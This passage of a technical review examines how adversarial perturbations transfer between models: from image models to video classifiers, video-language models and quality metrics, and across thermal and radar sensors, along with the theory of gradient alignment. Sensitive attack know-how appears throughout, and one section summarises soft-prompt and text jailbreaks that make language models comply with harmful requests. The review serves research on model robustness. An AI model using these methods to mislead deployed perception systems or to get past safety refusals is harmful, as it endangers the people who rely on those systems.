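| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 90.6% | 64.9% | 45.2% |
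| TimeSformer, Kinetics-400 | 75.6% | 51.8% | 35.8% |
| TimeSformer, Something-Something | 45.1% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| ResNet3D, Kinetics-400 | 60.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% |
| ResNet3D, Something-Something | 26.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% |

Something-Something's labels describe movements, such as pushing an object from left to right, and a single frame is often not enough to identify them. Even without prompts, the attack halved TimeSformer's accuracy on this dataset. Image-to-video transfer therefore does not depend entirely on datasets where the background reveals the action. But TimeSformer classified fewer than half the clips correctly before the attack, and its correct answers may have been easy to change.

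The prompts clearly helped, but the attack with prompts used each video's label and a surrogate that had learned from the target's training data, while the attack without prompts used no labels. Either the labels or the surrogate's training could explain the gain. Prompts also helped less on Something-Something than on Kinetics-400, though one would expect the reverse if motion information were the main reason.

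A surrogate that recognises actions well does not necessarily produce strong attacks. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, classified Kinetics-400 clips more accurately than the other adapted models, at 67.3%. Yet its perturbations were the weakest, leaving TimeSformer with 56.7% accuracy.

The one-step results show why the missing noise control matters. Without prompts, a one-step attack left ResNet3D with 22% to 24% accuracy on Kinetics-400, and the result varied little across four surrogates. A basic iterative attack left it with 42% to 45%. As in the 2022 experiment, the one-step attack's larger average change may explain part of the difference.

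### Video-language models

A video-language model generates text answers to written questions about a video. An image encoder turns selected frames into features, a projector converts the features into a form that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four such models with perturbations computed on BLIP-2, which accepts images and text but not video.

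Their attack, I2V-MLLM, lowers three kinds of cosine similarity, each over 50 steps with a budget of 16:

- between the clean and perturbed frames' features in the image encoder
- between the clean and perturbed frames' features in the projector
- between the perturbed frames' features in the projector and a caption that states the correct answer

The attack works almost as well when the attacker doesn't know the correct answer. In a side test, using the question instead of the caption lowered the average success rate from 49.36% to 48.34%.

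An attack succeeds if the model answers a question correctly for the clean video and incorrectly for the perturbed one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether an answer matches the correct one. The table shows results on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos. In the I2V columns, the surrogate is CLIP.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after I2V | ASR of I2V | Accuracy after I2V-MLLM | ASR of I2V-MLLM |
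|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.89% | 51.53% | 32.17% | 34.72% | 48.39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 48.95% | 43.63% | 33.39% | 29.33% | 45.54% |
| VideoChat | 60.24% | 49.57% | 41.13% | 26.08% | 63.09% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.81% | 46.49% | 36.51% | 17.07% | 74.91% |

The new attack's average success rate is 57.98%. On a second question set, MSRVTT-QA, Huang and colleagues report an average of 58.26% in their abstract, but the four rates in their results average 60.76%.

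Success rates exaggerate the damage in this experiment because they count answers that change from right to wrong but not those that change from wrong to right. One of the older attacks had a 30.48% success rate against Video-LLaMA on MSRVTT-QA, even though the model's accuracy rose from 31.42% to 32.56%. A 30% success rate can therefore reflect unstable answers with no net loss of accuracy. Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. On MSVD-QA, I2V-MLLM cut average accuracy from 56.0% to 26.8%, while I2V with CLIP cut it only to 47.8%. On MSRVTT-QA, I2V had little effect, reducing accuracy from 34.8% to 32.6%.

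I2V-MLLM was most effective against VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, which reuse BLIP-2's image encoder and its projector, the Q-Former. An attacker with BLIP-2 therefore already has something close to these parts of both targets. Huang and colleagues classify all four targets as black-box models, but these two are a much easier test of transfer than the others.

Huang and colleagues' own comparison of surrogates supports this reading. LLaVA, an image-language model with a simpler projector, did 18 points worse than BLIP-2 against Video-LLaMA and 13 points worse against VideoChat, but only 7 points worse against Chat-UniVi and 2 points worse against LLaVA-NeXT-Video. They attribute BLIP-2's advantage to the Q-Former's richer interaction between images and text, but that would not obviously explain why the advantage is largest against the two targets that contain a Q-Former from BLIP-2.

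The perturbations also worked against video description. Huang and colleagues asked the models to describe the videos from the question-answering test and had GPT-4o-mini score the descriptions from 0 to 100. Video-LLaMA's score fell from 51.60 to 3.65 and VideoChat's from 54.16 to 6.95. Chat-UniVi fell to 22.04 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video to 38.04, from about 60 each. The two models that share parts with BLIP-2 again had the largest drops.

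Average success on MSVD-QA rose with the budget, from 18.22% at 2 to 40.66% at 8 and 69.79% at 32. Because the answers are unstable, the figure for a budget of 2 may reflect little real damage.

All four targets use Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023, so the rates are not reliable estimates for the video models of late 2026. The more recent *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks models that describe driving scenes and measures how much the meaning of the description changes. Such a change is harder to interpret than a wrong label, because getting a car's colour wrong and overlooking a pedestrian both change the description.

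### Unknown frame sampling

Video-language models usually process only a few frames of each video. Video-LLaMA, for example, takes at most eight in these tests. An attacker who perturbs only some frames can't be sure that the model will use those frames.

Huang and colleagues measured the problem using an older attack that perturbs selected frames, which they computed on Video-LLaMA itself. When the attack perturbed 10% of the frames, an average of 1.35 of the model's eight frames were perturbed, and the attack succeeded on 23.12% of questions. At 50%, about four of the eight were perturbed, and the success rate was 34.31%. When all eight were perturbed, it reached 64.14%.

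Computing a perturbation for every frame ensures that the target model samples only perturbed frames, but it requires more computation. I2V-MLLM instead divides the video into short segments, computes a perturbation for the first frame of each, called the key frame, and copies it to the rest of the segment, so every frame is still perturbed. Key frames make up 30% of the video, so a 300-frame video has 90 segments of three or four frames.

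Copying raised average success from 32.65% to 57.98%. Huang and colleagues also tried blending smoothly from one key frame's perturbation to the next, which gave 52.55%, and shifting the perturbation to follow moving objects. Shifting gave only 42.69%, perhaps because it distorts the pattern.

This is nearly the reverse of the approach taken by Kim and colleagues, who made the perturbation differ as much as possible between neighbouring frames. Here, most neighbouring frames carry identical perturbations. The difference can be explained by how the target models sample video. A classifier that processes long runs of frames can react to sudden changes between them. A model that takes eight widely spaced frames receives little information about those changes, so perturbing every sampled frame matters more.

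### Quality scores instead of labels

Video quality metrics are models that predict how good a video looks to viewers. They don't assign class labels, so the success of an attack on them has to be measured another way. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics*, Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations using an image quality metric together with CLIP, then tested them on three video quality metrics. They used ten videos of 75 frames each, although they give the number of videos as twelve in their introduction.

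Gotin and colleagues attacked each video with budgets from 1 to 50 and between 1 and 20 iterations. Stronger attacks do more visible damage, so an accurate metric should give steadily lower scores as attack strength increases. They correlated the scores with a falling straight line and took the absolute value. A result near 1 means the metric tracked the damage, and a low result means the attack succeeded.

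With SPAQ as the image metric, the correlations were 0.404 for the target VSFA, 0.390 for MDTVSFA and 0.439 for TiVQA. A standard iterative attack on SPAQ alone gave 0.544, 0.608 and 0.480. AttackVQA, a black-box attack designed for video quality metrics, did better against VSFA, at 0.335, but worse against the other two.

Correlations near 0.4 mean that the scores had become almost unrelated to the damage. Each correlation covers only a handful of settings, and unrelated numbers give an average absolute correlation of about 0.42 with five points and 0.34 with seven, so the small differences between the best attacks are probably not meaningful. Taking absolute values also hides the worst outcome, because if a metric's scores rose in a straight line as the video got worse, the absolute correlation would be 1 and the attack would look like a complete failure.

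CLIP accounted for most of the attack's effect. Against VSFA, perturbations computed on an image quality metric alone left a correlation of 0.849, and adding CLIP lowered it to 0.472. This is weak evidence for transfer from image quality metrics to video quality metrics, and stronger evidence that a general image model makes a useful surrogate. Gotin and colleagues also added a term that keeps the perturbation similar from frame to frame, to make it less noticeable. With this term, the correlation rose slightly to 0.515, but the rank correlation fell from 0.430 to 0.354, so the term's effect on the attack is unclear.

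### Comparing the reported rates

The fraction of clean accuracy that an attack removes gives a rough way to compare studies. If accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, for example, the fraction is one half. In studies that use only correctly classified clips, clean accuracy is 100%, so the fraction equals the attack's success rate. The last column below is calculated from the published figures. The perturbation budget is 16 in every row except the last.

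| Study | Surrogate | Targets and data | Reported result | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Four image models | Six video classifiers, Kinetics-400 | 77.88% ASR | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues | Four image models | Six video classifiers, UCF-101 | 65.68% ASR | 66% |
| Wang, Guo and Wang | Four image models | Same six designs, Kinetics-400 | 82.29% ASR | 82% |
| Wang, Guo and Wang | Four image models | Same six designs, UCF-101 | 72.61% ASR | 73% |
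| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-101 | Same six designs, Kinetics-400 | 79.31% ASR | 71%, if all clips count |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-101 | Same six designs, UCF-101 | 51.96% ASR | 47%, if all clips count |
| Naseer and colleagues | DINO with prompts | TimeSformer, Kinetics-400 | 35.8% accuracy left | 53% |
| Huang and colleagues | BLIP-2 | Four video-language models, MSVD-QA | 57.98% ASR | 52% |
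| Huang and colleagues | BLIP-2 | Four video-language models, MSRVTT-QA | 60.76% ASR | 45% |
| Gotin and colleagues | SPAQ and CLIP | VSFA quality metric | Correlation of 0.404 | Not applicable |

Only the first four rows support a direct comparison between attacks. Kim and colleagues attacked similar targets, but they used a universal perturbation, which is harder to make than one computed for each clip. Naseer and colleagues gave the attacker the target's training data, and two of Huang and colleagues' four targets share parts with the surrogate. The lower losses in those rows do not show that newer models are more robust, because the task, the surrogate and the target all changed.

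### Defences and the reverse direction

These studies concentrate on attacks, and Wang, Guo and Wang leave defences to future work, but some of the results are relevant to simple countermeasures. Choosing frames unpredictably should help against an attacker who perturbs only some of them, but not against one who perturbs every frame. Starting the clip a few frames later would do little against the universal pattern, which worked equally well when shifted. A detector that looks for flicker might catch that pattern, but it could miss perturbations that stay the same for several frames or change smoothly.

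There is much less evidence about transfer from video models to image models. The 2022 experiment showed that a perturbation computed on a video model disturbs an image model's features, but it did not give a success rate.

Naseer and colleagues also tested their prompts on image targets, although their surrogate was still an image model. They trained the prompts on ImageNet pictures at several resolutions to imitate change over time. With DeiT-B, a vision transformer, as the surrogate, the success rate against another vision transformer was 95.64%, compared with 78.90% for an earlier attack. Misleading a model about motion cannot explain the gain, because the targets had no time dimension. As with blended frames, varied inputs probably keep a perturbation from depending too closely on one surrogate.

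## Theory: why a perturbation misleads a second model

The image-to-video experiments measure how often a perturbation carries over, but don't explain why. The usual explanation starts from a linear approximation of the target model's loss. This approximation makes the model condition measurable, because it requires only that the perturbation point at least slightly in a direction that raises the target's loss.

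### The first-order approximation

Write v for the gradient of the target's loss. Each entry of v gives the rate at which the loss rises as one input value increases. For a small perturbation δ,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + δ·v.

The inner product δ·v multiplies each change by the matching entry of v and adds the results. The attacker doesn't have v, so they must use the surrogate's gradient, u, instead.

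*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much weaker an attack becomes when it is computed on a surrogate instead of the target. Let u and v be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the input, and θ the angle between them. If the perturbation's length is limited to ε, the best attack on the surrogate is δ = ε u/|u|, which raises the target's loss by ε|v| cos θ. A white-box attacker, who has the target's parameters, could raise it by ε|v|, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. The length of v also matters, because a target with a steep loss is vulnerable to any attack that is even roughly aligned with v.

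Most of the image-to-video experiments limit the change to each pixel value instead. The best first-order attack is then the fast gradient sign method, applied to the surrogate's gradient. The approximation also applies to perturbations computed without a label. I2V, for example, finds δ by disturbing features, but the effect on the target is still δ·v to first order.

### How little alignment is enough

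A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the entries of the target's gradient look like independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Random noise that adds +ε or −ε to each value mostly cancels out. It typically changes the loss by εσ√150,528, or about 388εσ, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A sign attack on the target itself makes every term positive. The average absolute value of a Gaussian entry is √(2/π)σ, or about 0.80σ, so the attack raises the loss by about 120,000εσ, roughly 310 times the effect of noise of the same size.

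Suppose the attacker uses a surrogate whose gradient has correlation r with the target's. The signs of the surrogate's gradient recover a fraction r of the white-box effect, and the rest of the target's gradient acts like noise. The attack therefore has about 310r times the effect of noise, which is still about 15 times when r = 0.05. When r = 0, the perturbation has no more effect than noise of the same size.

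With a correlation of 0.05, the attack moves about 51.6% of the pixel values in the harmful direction and 48.4% in the harmless one. Over 150,528 values, this small difference adds up to a non-negligible effect.

Averaging the gradients of several surrogates can enlarge the majority. If the gradients of four surrogates all have correlation 0.05 with the target's gradient and with one another, their average has correlation 0.093 with the target's, and the attack's effect rises from 15 to 29 times that of noise. The gain is smaller if the extra surrogates are less well aligned, which may be why adding three image models to ResNet-101 helped so little in the 2022 experiment.

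Real networks have gradient correlations in this range. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the cosine between the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images that all five classified correctly. For large arrays with a mean near zero, the cosine nearly equals the correlation. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and Liu and colleagues described the gradients as almost orthogonal. But two unrelated gradients with this many entries would typically have a cosine of only about ±0.003, and the average over 100 images would be even closer to zero.

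The next table compares some of their results with the worked example. The sign attacks and the noise each changed pixel values by about 23 levels (root mean square).

| Surrogate | Target | Gradient cosine | Predicted effect, relative to noise | Target accuracy after attack | Target accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | 0.04 | 12 times | 29% | 83% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 0.02 | 6 times | 25% | 83% |
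| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 0.01 | 3 times | 46% | 83% |
| ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 3 times | 15% | 67% |
| VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 6 times | 8% | 67% |

Across all 20 pairs of different models, accuracy was 8% to 46% under transferred attacks and 67% to 86% under noise. So even at a cosine of 0.01, transferred attacks reduced accuracy much more than noise did. The cosine doesn't fully predict transfer, because it is the same in both directions, yet perturbations from ResNet-152 did far more damage to GoogLeNet than GoogLeNet's did to ResNet-152. GoogLeNet was also more sensitive to noise, which suggests that its loss is steeper.

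The approximation also implies that a transferred perturbation has to be larger than a white-box one. Liu and colleagues' iterative attack, with changes of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels, fooled the surrogate on every image, but the other models' accuracy stayed between 84% and 100%. At about 23 levels, the same kind of attack reduced their accuracy to between 5% and 39%.

### Limits of the approximation

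The factor of 310 depends on how the gradient is spread over the image. For any gradient, the factor equals the sum of the entries' absolute values divided by the gradient's Euclidean length. It would be 388 if all entries had the same size and 1 if the loss depended on a single value. It also grows with the square root of the number of values, so a pattern that covers only part of the image has a smaller advantage over noise.

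A perturbation that raises the target model's loss causes a misclassification only if the loss rises far enough for another class to overtake the correct one. The increase must be larger when the model is more confident in the correct class. This is one reason why a loss calculation cannot be converted directly into an attack success rate.

The loss is also not linear over a budget of 16 or 23 levels. Liu and colleagues plotted the answers of their five models around one photograph of an anemone fish. Moving the image along VGG-16's gradient soon misled all five, as expected. Moving it the opposite way also led to errors sooner than moving it in a random direction did, whereas if the loss were linear, it would have made the correct answer more certain.

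The curvature of the surrogate's loss surface affects transfer because an iterative attack may climb a narrow peak that the target's surface doesn't have. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), surrogates trained to agree with other models had flatter loss surfaces and produced perturbations that transferred better.

### Adding the sensors

When the surrogate and the target use different sensors, their gradients u and v are no longer comparable. The surrogate's gradient might be defined over the pixels of a colour photograph and the target's over the pixels of a thermal image, so their inner product has no meaning, even though both systems observe the same scene.

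Let p list small physical changes to the scene, such as changes in the colour or temperature of each patch of a surface. Let the matrix C describe how the visible camera responds, so that the photograph changes by Cp, and let T do the same for the thermal camera. The thermal model's loss then rises by

v·(Tp) = (Tᵀv)·p.

Tᵀv is the thermal model's gradient with respect to the scene, and Cᵀu is the visible model's. An attacker who knows only the visible system will align p with Cᵀu, so transfer depends on how closely Cᵀu aligns with Tᵀv. This alignment combines the sensor and model conditions in one quantity.

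If Tp = 0, the thermal model's loss does not change, whatever v is, even if the model has the same internal features as the visible one. When r = 0 in the worked example, by contrast, the perturbation still reached the target and acted as noise.

A weak sensor response can be almost as bad for the attacker. If the thermal camera records a pattern at one tenth of its original contrast and the correlation stays at 0.05, the effect falls from 15 to about 1.5 times that of full-strength noise. Low resolution also reduces the effect. A single-channel thermal image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 values, so the factor of 310 drops to about 51, and a correlation of 0.05 gives 2.6 times the effect of noise.

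The same algebra shows why joint design is much easier than transfer. Suppose Cᵀu and Tᵀv are perpendicular and equally long, so that a physical change made for one camera has no first-order effect on the other. An attacker who knows both vectors can choose p halfway between them. If the overall length of p is limited, this choice achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best possible effect on each model.

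### Why gradients line up

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains useful after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A useful but non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the correct label using a small perturbation. If two models rely on that feature, the same perturbation will mislead both.

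In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard classifier gave a different, randomly chosen answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Since the visible content no longer matched the labels, the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary images.

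This fits the first-order picture. If a share s of each gradient's squared length comes from features that two models use in the same way, and the rest is unrelated, then the cosine between the gradients is s. An overlap of 5% is enough for r = 0.05. Shared features need not be the whole explanation, since Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features.

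It is less clear how far models trained in different ways share these features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted non-robust versions of images from a supervised classifier, then used them to train other kinds of model. On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training on these images achieved 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave. Features from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, achieved only 14%. With robust versions of the images, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between training methods.

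That can't be true of every pair of models. In the experiments by Naseer and colleagues, perturbations from DINO, which learned without labels, clearly lowered a supervised video transformer's accuracy, although the experiments had no noise control. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports the part of the result about robust models, reporting that perturbations computed on a robust classifier transfer better to standard classifiers. Features that survive small changes seem to be more widely shared among models than fragile ones.

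Demontis and colleagues tested gradient alignment by training several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, with separate training images for surrogates and targets. For each kind they made a simpler and a more complex version by varying regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The cosine between surrogate and target gradients correlated with how much of the white-box error rate remained after transfer. Simpler surrogates transferred better on average, because their loss surfaces were smoother and varied less with the training sample. Simpler targets were harder to mislead. The main findings also held for classifiers that detect Android malware.

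These results compare versions of the same learning algorithm, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity across algorithms. The results therefore don't imply that AlexNet should have been a better surrogate for video models than the much deeper ResNet-101.

A correlation does not show that gradient alignment causes transfer, but other researchers have changed the alignment deliberately. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small networks for handwritten digits, eight trained toward parallel gradients and eight toward perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also reports lower transfer between models with less aligned gradients, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.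 The extra training may have changed the networks in other ways, but the effect on digits is large and in the predicted direction.

Architecture influences alignment because it affects which details a model uses. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues found that blurring some patches of an image hurt ResNet-50, a convolutional network, much more than the vision transformer DeiT-B. When they filled the image with copies of one small patch, ResNet-50 was more accurate than DeiT-B. Convolutional networks appear to depend more on local texture, so their gradients contain fine detail that a transformer partly ignores.

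Lin and colleagues then attacked eight vision transformers with perturbations from ResNet-50. The transformers' average accuracy was 93.7% on clean images and 28.8% to 61.6% under five existing attacks. Randomly warping the image at each step, so that the attack couldn't rely on exact local shapes, lowered average accuracy to 22.0%. When the perturbations came from Inception-v3, another convolutional network, the same warping attack lowered it to 34.0%. A difference in architecture makes transfer harder, but a better attack can recover much of the lost transfer.

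The evidence on shared pretraining is mixed. The BLIP-2 attack worked best on the two models that contain parts of BLIP-2, but sharing parameters is a much closer link than sharing training data. In the 2022 experiment, the two video classifiers apparently pretrained on ImageNet were the hardest to mislead on Kinetics-400. Neither experiment varied the pretraining while keeping everything else fixed.

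### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

An attacker with access to a model's internals could perturb its features instead of its input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange their features in nearly the same way.

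The proof uses two networks that give the same answer for every input. One computes features φ(x) and combines them with weights w. The other rotates the features and rotates the weights to compensate. Any change to x affects both outputs equally, so an input attack transfers perfectly. But a change δ added directly to the features shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and there are H features, the best attack on the first network has, on average, zero effect on the second. It typically raises or lowers the second output by √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, or about 1.2% for 4,096 features.

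Gupta and colleagues checked this on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations of the input transferred almost as well as they worked on the surrogate, but perturbations of a middle layer mostly failed to transfer. They occasionally succeeded at the earliest layer tested, where the networks may not have diverged as much.

Language models gave a similar result. The researchers optimised "soft prompts", sequences of 80 artificial word representations, to make one model comply with harmful requests. The prompts often worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model, where the average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9, but seldom on independently trained models, where it was below 0.05. The soft prompts were unstable even on the model used to create them, which limits the comparison.

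I2V is an input attack by this definition. It uses a layer's features to choose the perturbation but applies it to the pixels, which the image and video models both take as input.

The distinction is harder to apply to models that process both images and text. Earlier researchers had found that image jailbreaks, images that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, hardly transfer between such models. Gupta and colleagues created text jailbreaks that did transfer, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. They suggest that an image acts like an internal perturbation in these models, because a model-specific encoder and projector turn it into features for the language model.

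Whether pixels count as input then depends on the model's design. The result may also be partly due to the difficulty of the goal. A jailbreak, like a targeted attack, needs a particular kind of answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, targeted perturbations from a single surrogate produced the chosen label on another model at most 5% of the time. Untargeted pixel perturbations from BLIP-2, however, did mislead video-language models.

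### Does convergence between models imply transfer?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models become more alike internally as they improve, even if they process different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. If the hypothesis is right, a perturbation made for a vision model might also mislead models for other sensors. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that convergence might eventually permit representation attacks that work on many models.

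The convergence may be narrower than it first appeared. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely two models agree on the similarity of every pair of inputs. Another counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, computed both for 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to find the scores expected by chance. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of features, and picking the best of many layer pairs raises it further.

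After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Video and language models showed the same pattern. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for the choice of the best layer pair can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the overall structure converges remains an open question. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a study of four language models, favours the view that convergence is real but depends on architecture.

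Even complete agreement on clean inputs would not imply transfer. Suppose an input has two values, a and b, that are always equal in ordinary data. One model's feature is the average, (a + b)/2, and the other's is (a + b)/2 + 10(a − b). The two features are identical on every ordinary input, so any similarity measure gives a perfect score. But raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 changes the second model's feature by 20 and leaves the first model's unchanged. The cosine between their gradients is 0.05. Similarity scores describe how models respond to test data, and adversarial perturbations move inputs away from that data.

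*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) also notes that convergence often holds only up to transformations that roughly preserve distances, such as rotations. For example, the rotated network in Gupta and colleagues' proof has a perfect CKA of 1 with the original, because rotation doesn't change how similar two inputs are, yet an attack on its features doesn't transfer. Some of their independent language models also had CKA scores as high as 0.99.

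Tests on image classifiers gave similar results. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to compare networks, but Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found no attack whose success correlated consistently with CKA across 20 convolutional networks. They caution that success rates varied little between networks, which would make a real correlation hard to detect.

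A stronger kind of convergence would be enough for perturbations to transfer between models that share an input. If two models computed the same features, up to a rotation, for every input within the attacker's budget, and their final layers used those features in the same way, any perturbation within that budget would affect both equally. The similarity scores above don't test this, because they leave out perturbed inputs.

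*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalises the Platonic hypothesis as one underlying world observed through a separate "generator" for each kind of data. A sensor can be such a generator. Under this stronger convergence, a visible and a thermal model would have matching features for every possible scene, including scenes an attacker has altered. If a printed pattern left the thermal image unchanged, the thermal model's features would stay the same, so the visible model's would too, and the pattern could not mislead either model. A pattern that fools the visible model without appearing in the thermal image therefore proves that the two representations differ on that scene, however similar they are on ordinary ones.

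## Digital experiments across thermal, radar and sound data

In a digital experiment between sensors, researchers compute a perturbation on one sensor's data and add it directly to another's, so the experiment tests only the model condition.

The direct test of transfer from visible to thermal cameras would be to compute a perturbation using only colour photographs, add it unchanged to thermal images, and compare the thermal model's errors with its errors under random noise of the same size. A brief literature search found no clear example of this test, or of an equivalent test between optical images and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which combine the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite receives along its path. The search was too short to show that nobody has run either test.

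Adding a colour perturbation "unchanged" to a thermal image is also difficult, because the perturbation has three values per pixel and a thermal image normally has one. A standard formula converts colour to grey as 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, which reduces changes of +8 in red, −8 in green and +8 in blue to a single change of about −1.4. The researcher could instead copy the thermal channel three times and add the full colour perturbation, but the three channels would then differ, and a single-channel thermal camera could never produce such an image.

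### Visible, near-infrared and thermal images

The closest work on thermal images is on person re-identification. A re-identification system takes a picture of a person, called the query, and ranks a gallery of stored pictures by how likely they are to show the same person. Some systems search across sensors, for example by matching a colour photograph to thermal images.

In *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*, Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2024) computed universal perturbations against person re-identification systems with a budget of 8. Their attack adds a perturbation to a batch of visible images and adjusts it to move the images' features away from the right person and towards someone else. It then repeats this step with the updated perturbation on a batch of infrared or thermal images, and keeps alternating between the two types.

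The table shows rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person, for a re-identification model called AGW. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. RegDB contains thermal images, and SYSU contains near-infrared images, which record reflected light just beyond the visible range. Col.+Del. is an older universal attack that the researchers optimised on one kind of image and then fine-tuned on the other.

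| Dataset and perturbed query | No attack | Basic iterative attack | Col.+Del. | Alternating attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegDB, visible | 70.05% | 62.14% | 5.12% | 2.29% |
| RegDB, thermal | 70.49% | 63.71% | 4.92% | 1.93% |
| SYSU, visible | 47.50% | 39.14% | 3.23% | 1.11% |
| SYSU, near-infrared | 54.17% | 43.68% | 4.12% | 1.31% |

These results do not show transfer, although the paper's label for the first row, "Visible to Thermal", could suggest it. The label describes the direction of the search. The attacker perturbs a visible query and the system searches a gallery of clean thermal images, so no perturbation passes from one kind of image to the other.

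The alternating attack shows that a single pattern can work on both kinds of image. The size of the change doesn't explain this, since the fast gradient sign method made a large average change yet left rank-1 accuracy on RegDB above 65% for both kinds of query. But the attacker used thermal images and the model's gradients on them, so the pattern was designed jointly for both kinds of image. Col.+Del. also used both kinds. Testing its pattern on the second kind before the fine-tuning would be much closer to the missing experiment.

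A second paper by the same lead author, *Cross-Modality Attack Boosted by Gradient-Evolutionary Multiform Optimization* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), gets closer by looking for a universal perturbation that also works on a kind of image the attacker hasn't used. They first learn a pattern by gradient descent on one dataset that pairs two kinds of image. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate patterns and keeps the best, then finds a sparse addition that makes the pattern work on models for two other datasets. They report better transfer than earlier attacks. But the pattern draws on several kinds of image from the start, so its success on a new kind wouldn't show that a perturbation made only for a visible-light camera transfers.

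In *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) train separate perturbation generators for colour, near-infrared and thermal images. They object to using one perturbation for both colour and near-infrared because the two sensors form images differently. Their argument gives a reason to expect poor transfer but does not measure it.

Transfer between two infrared models doesn't test transfer between sensors either. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) computed a single pattern resembling warm air currents on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on infrared images, then added it to other infrared images. The pattern changed the predicted scene for 48.5% of images, averaged over five CLIP models, or 47.1% without the model it was computed on. But the perturbation budget was 100, and plain stripe noise within the same budget changed the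 prediction for 36.4% of images on the same four models, so the optimised pattern's advantage was only about 11 points.

It is also unclear how many of the test images were infrared. Su and colleagues took them from five general remote-sensing datasets and removed those whose file names or metadata suggested they were RGB, so any colour photograph without such a label would have remained.

### Simulated and measured radar images

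The nearest evidence for radar comes from simulation. An attacker who knows their own vehicle can simulate synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of it without any of the defender's data. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether perturbations computed only on simulated images can mislead models trained on measured ones.

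The researchers used 1,345 pairs of images of ten types of military vehicle, each with a measured image and a matching simulated one. They trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on the simulated images, computed a perturbation on each with a budget of 16, and added it to the measured image in the pair. Eleven models trained on measured data then classified the perturbed images. The attack success rate is the share of these images that a model misclassifies. Since every model classified at least 99.78% of the clean images correctly, nearly all the errors come from the attack.

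The next table gives average success rates for a surrogate trained on measured images and for one trained on simulated images.

| Attack | Measured surrogate | Simulated surrogate |
|---|---|---|
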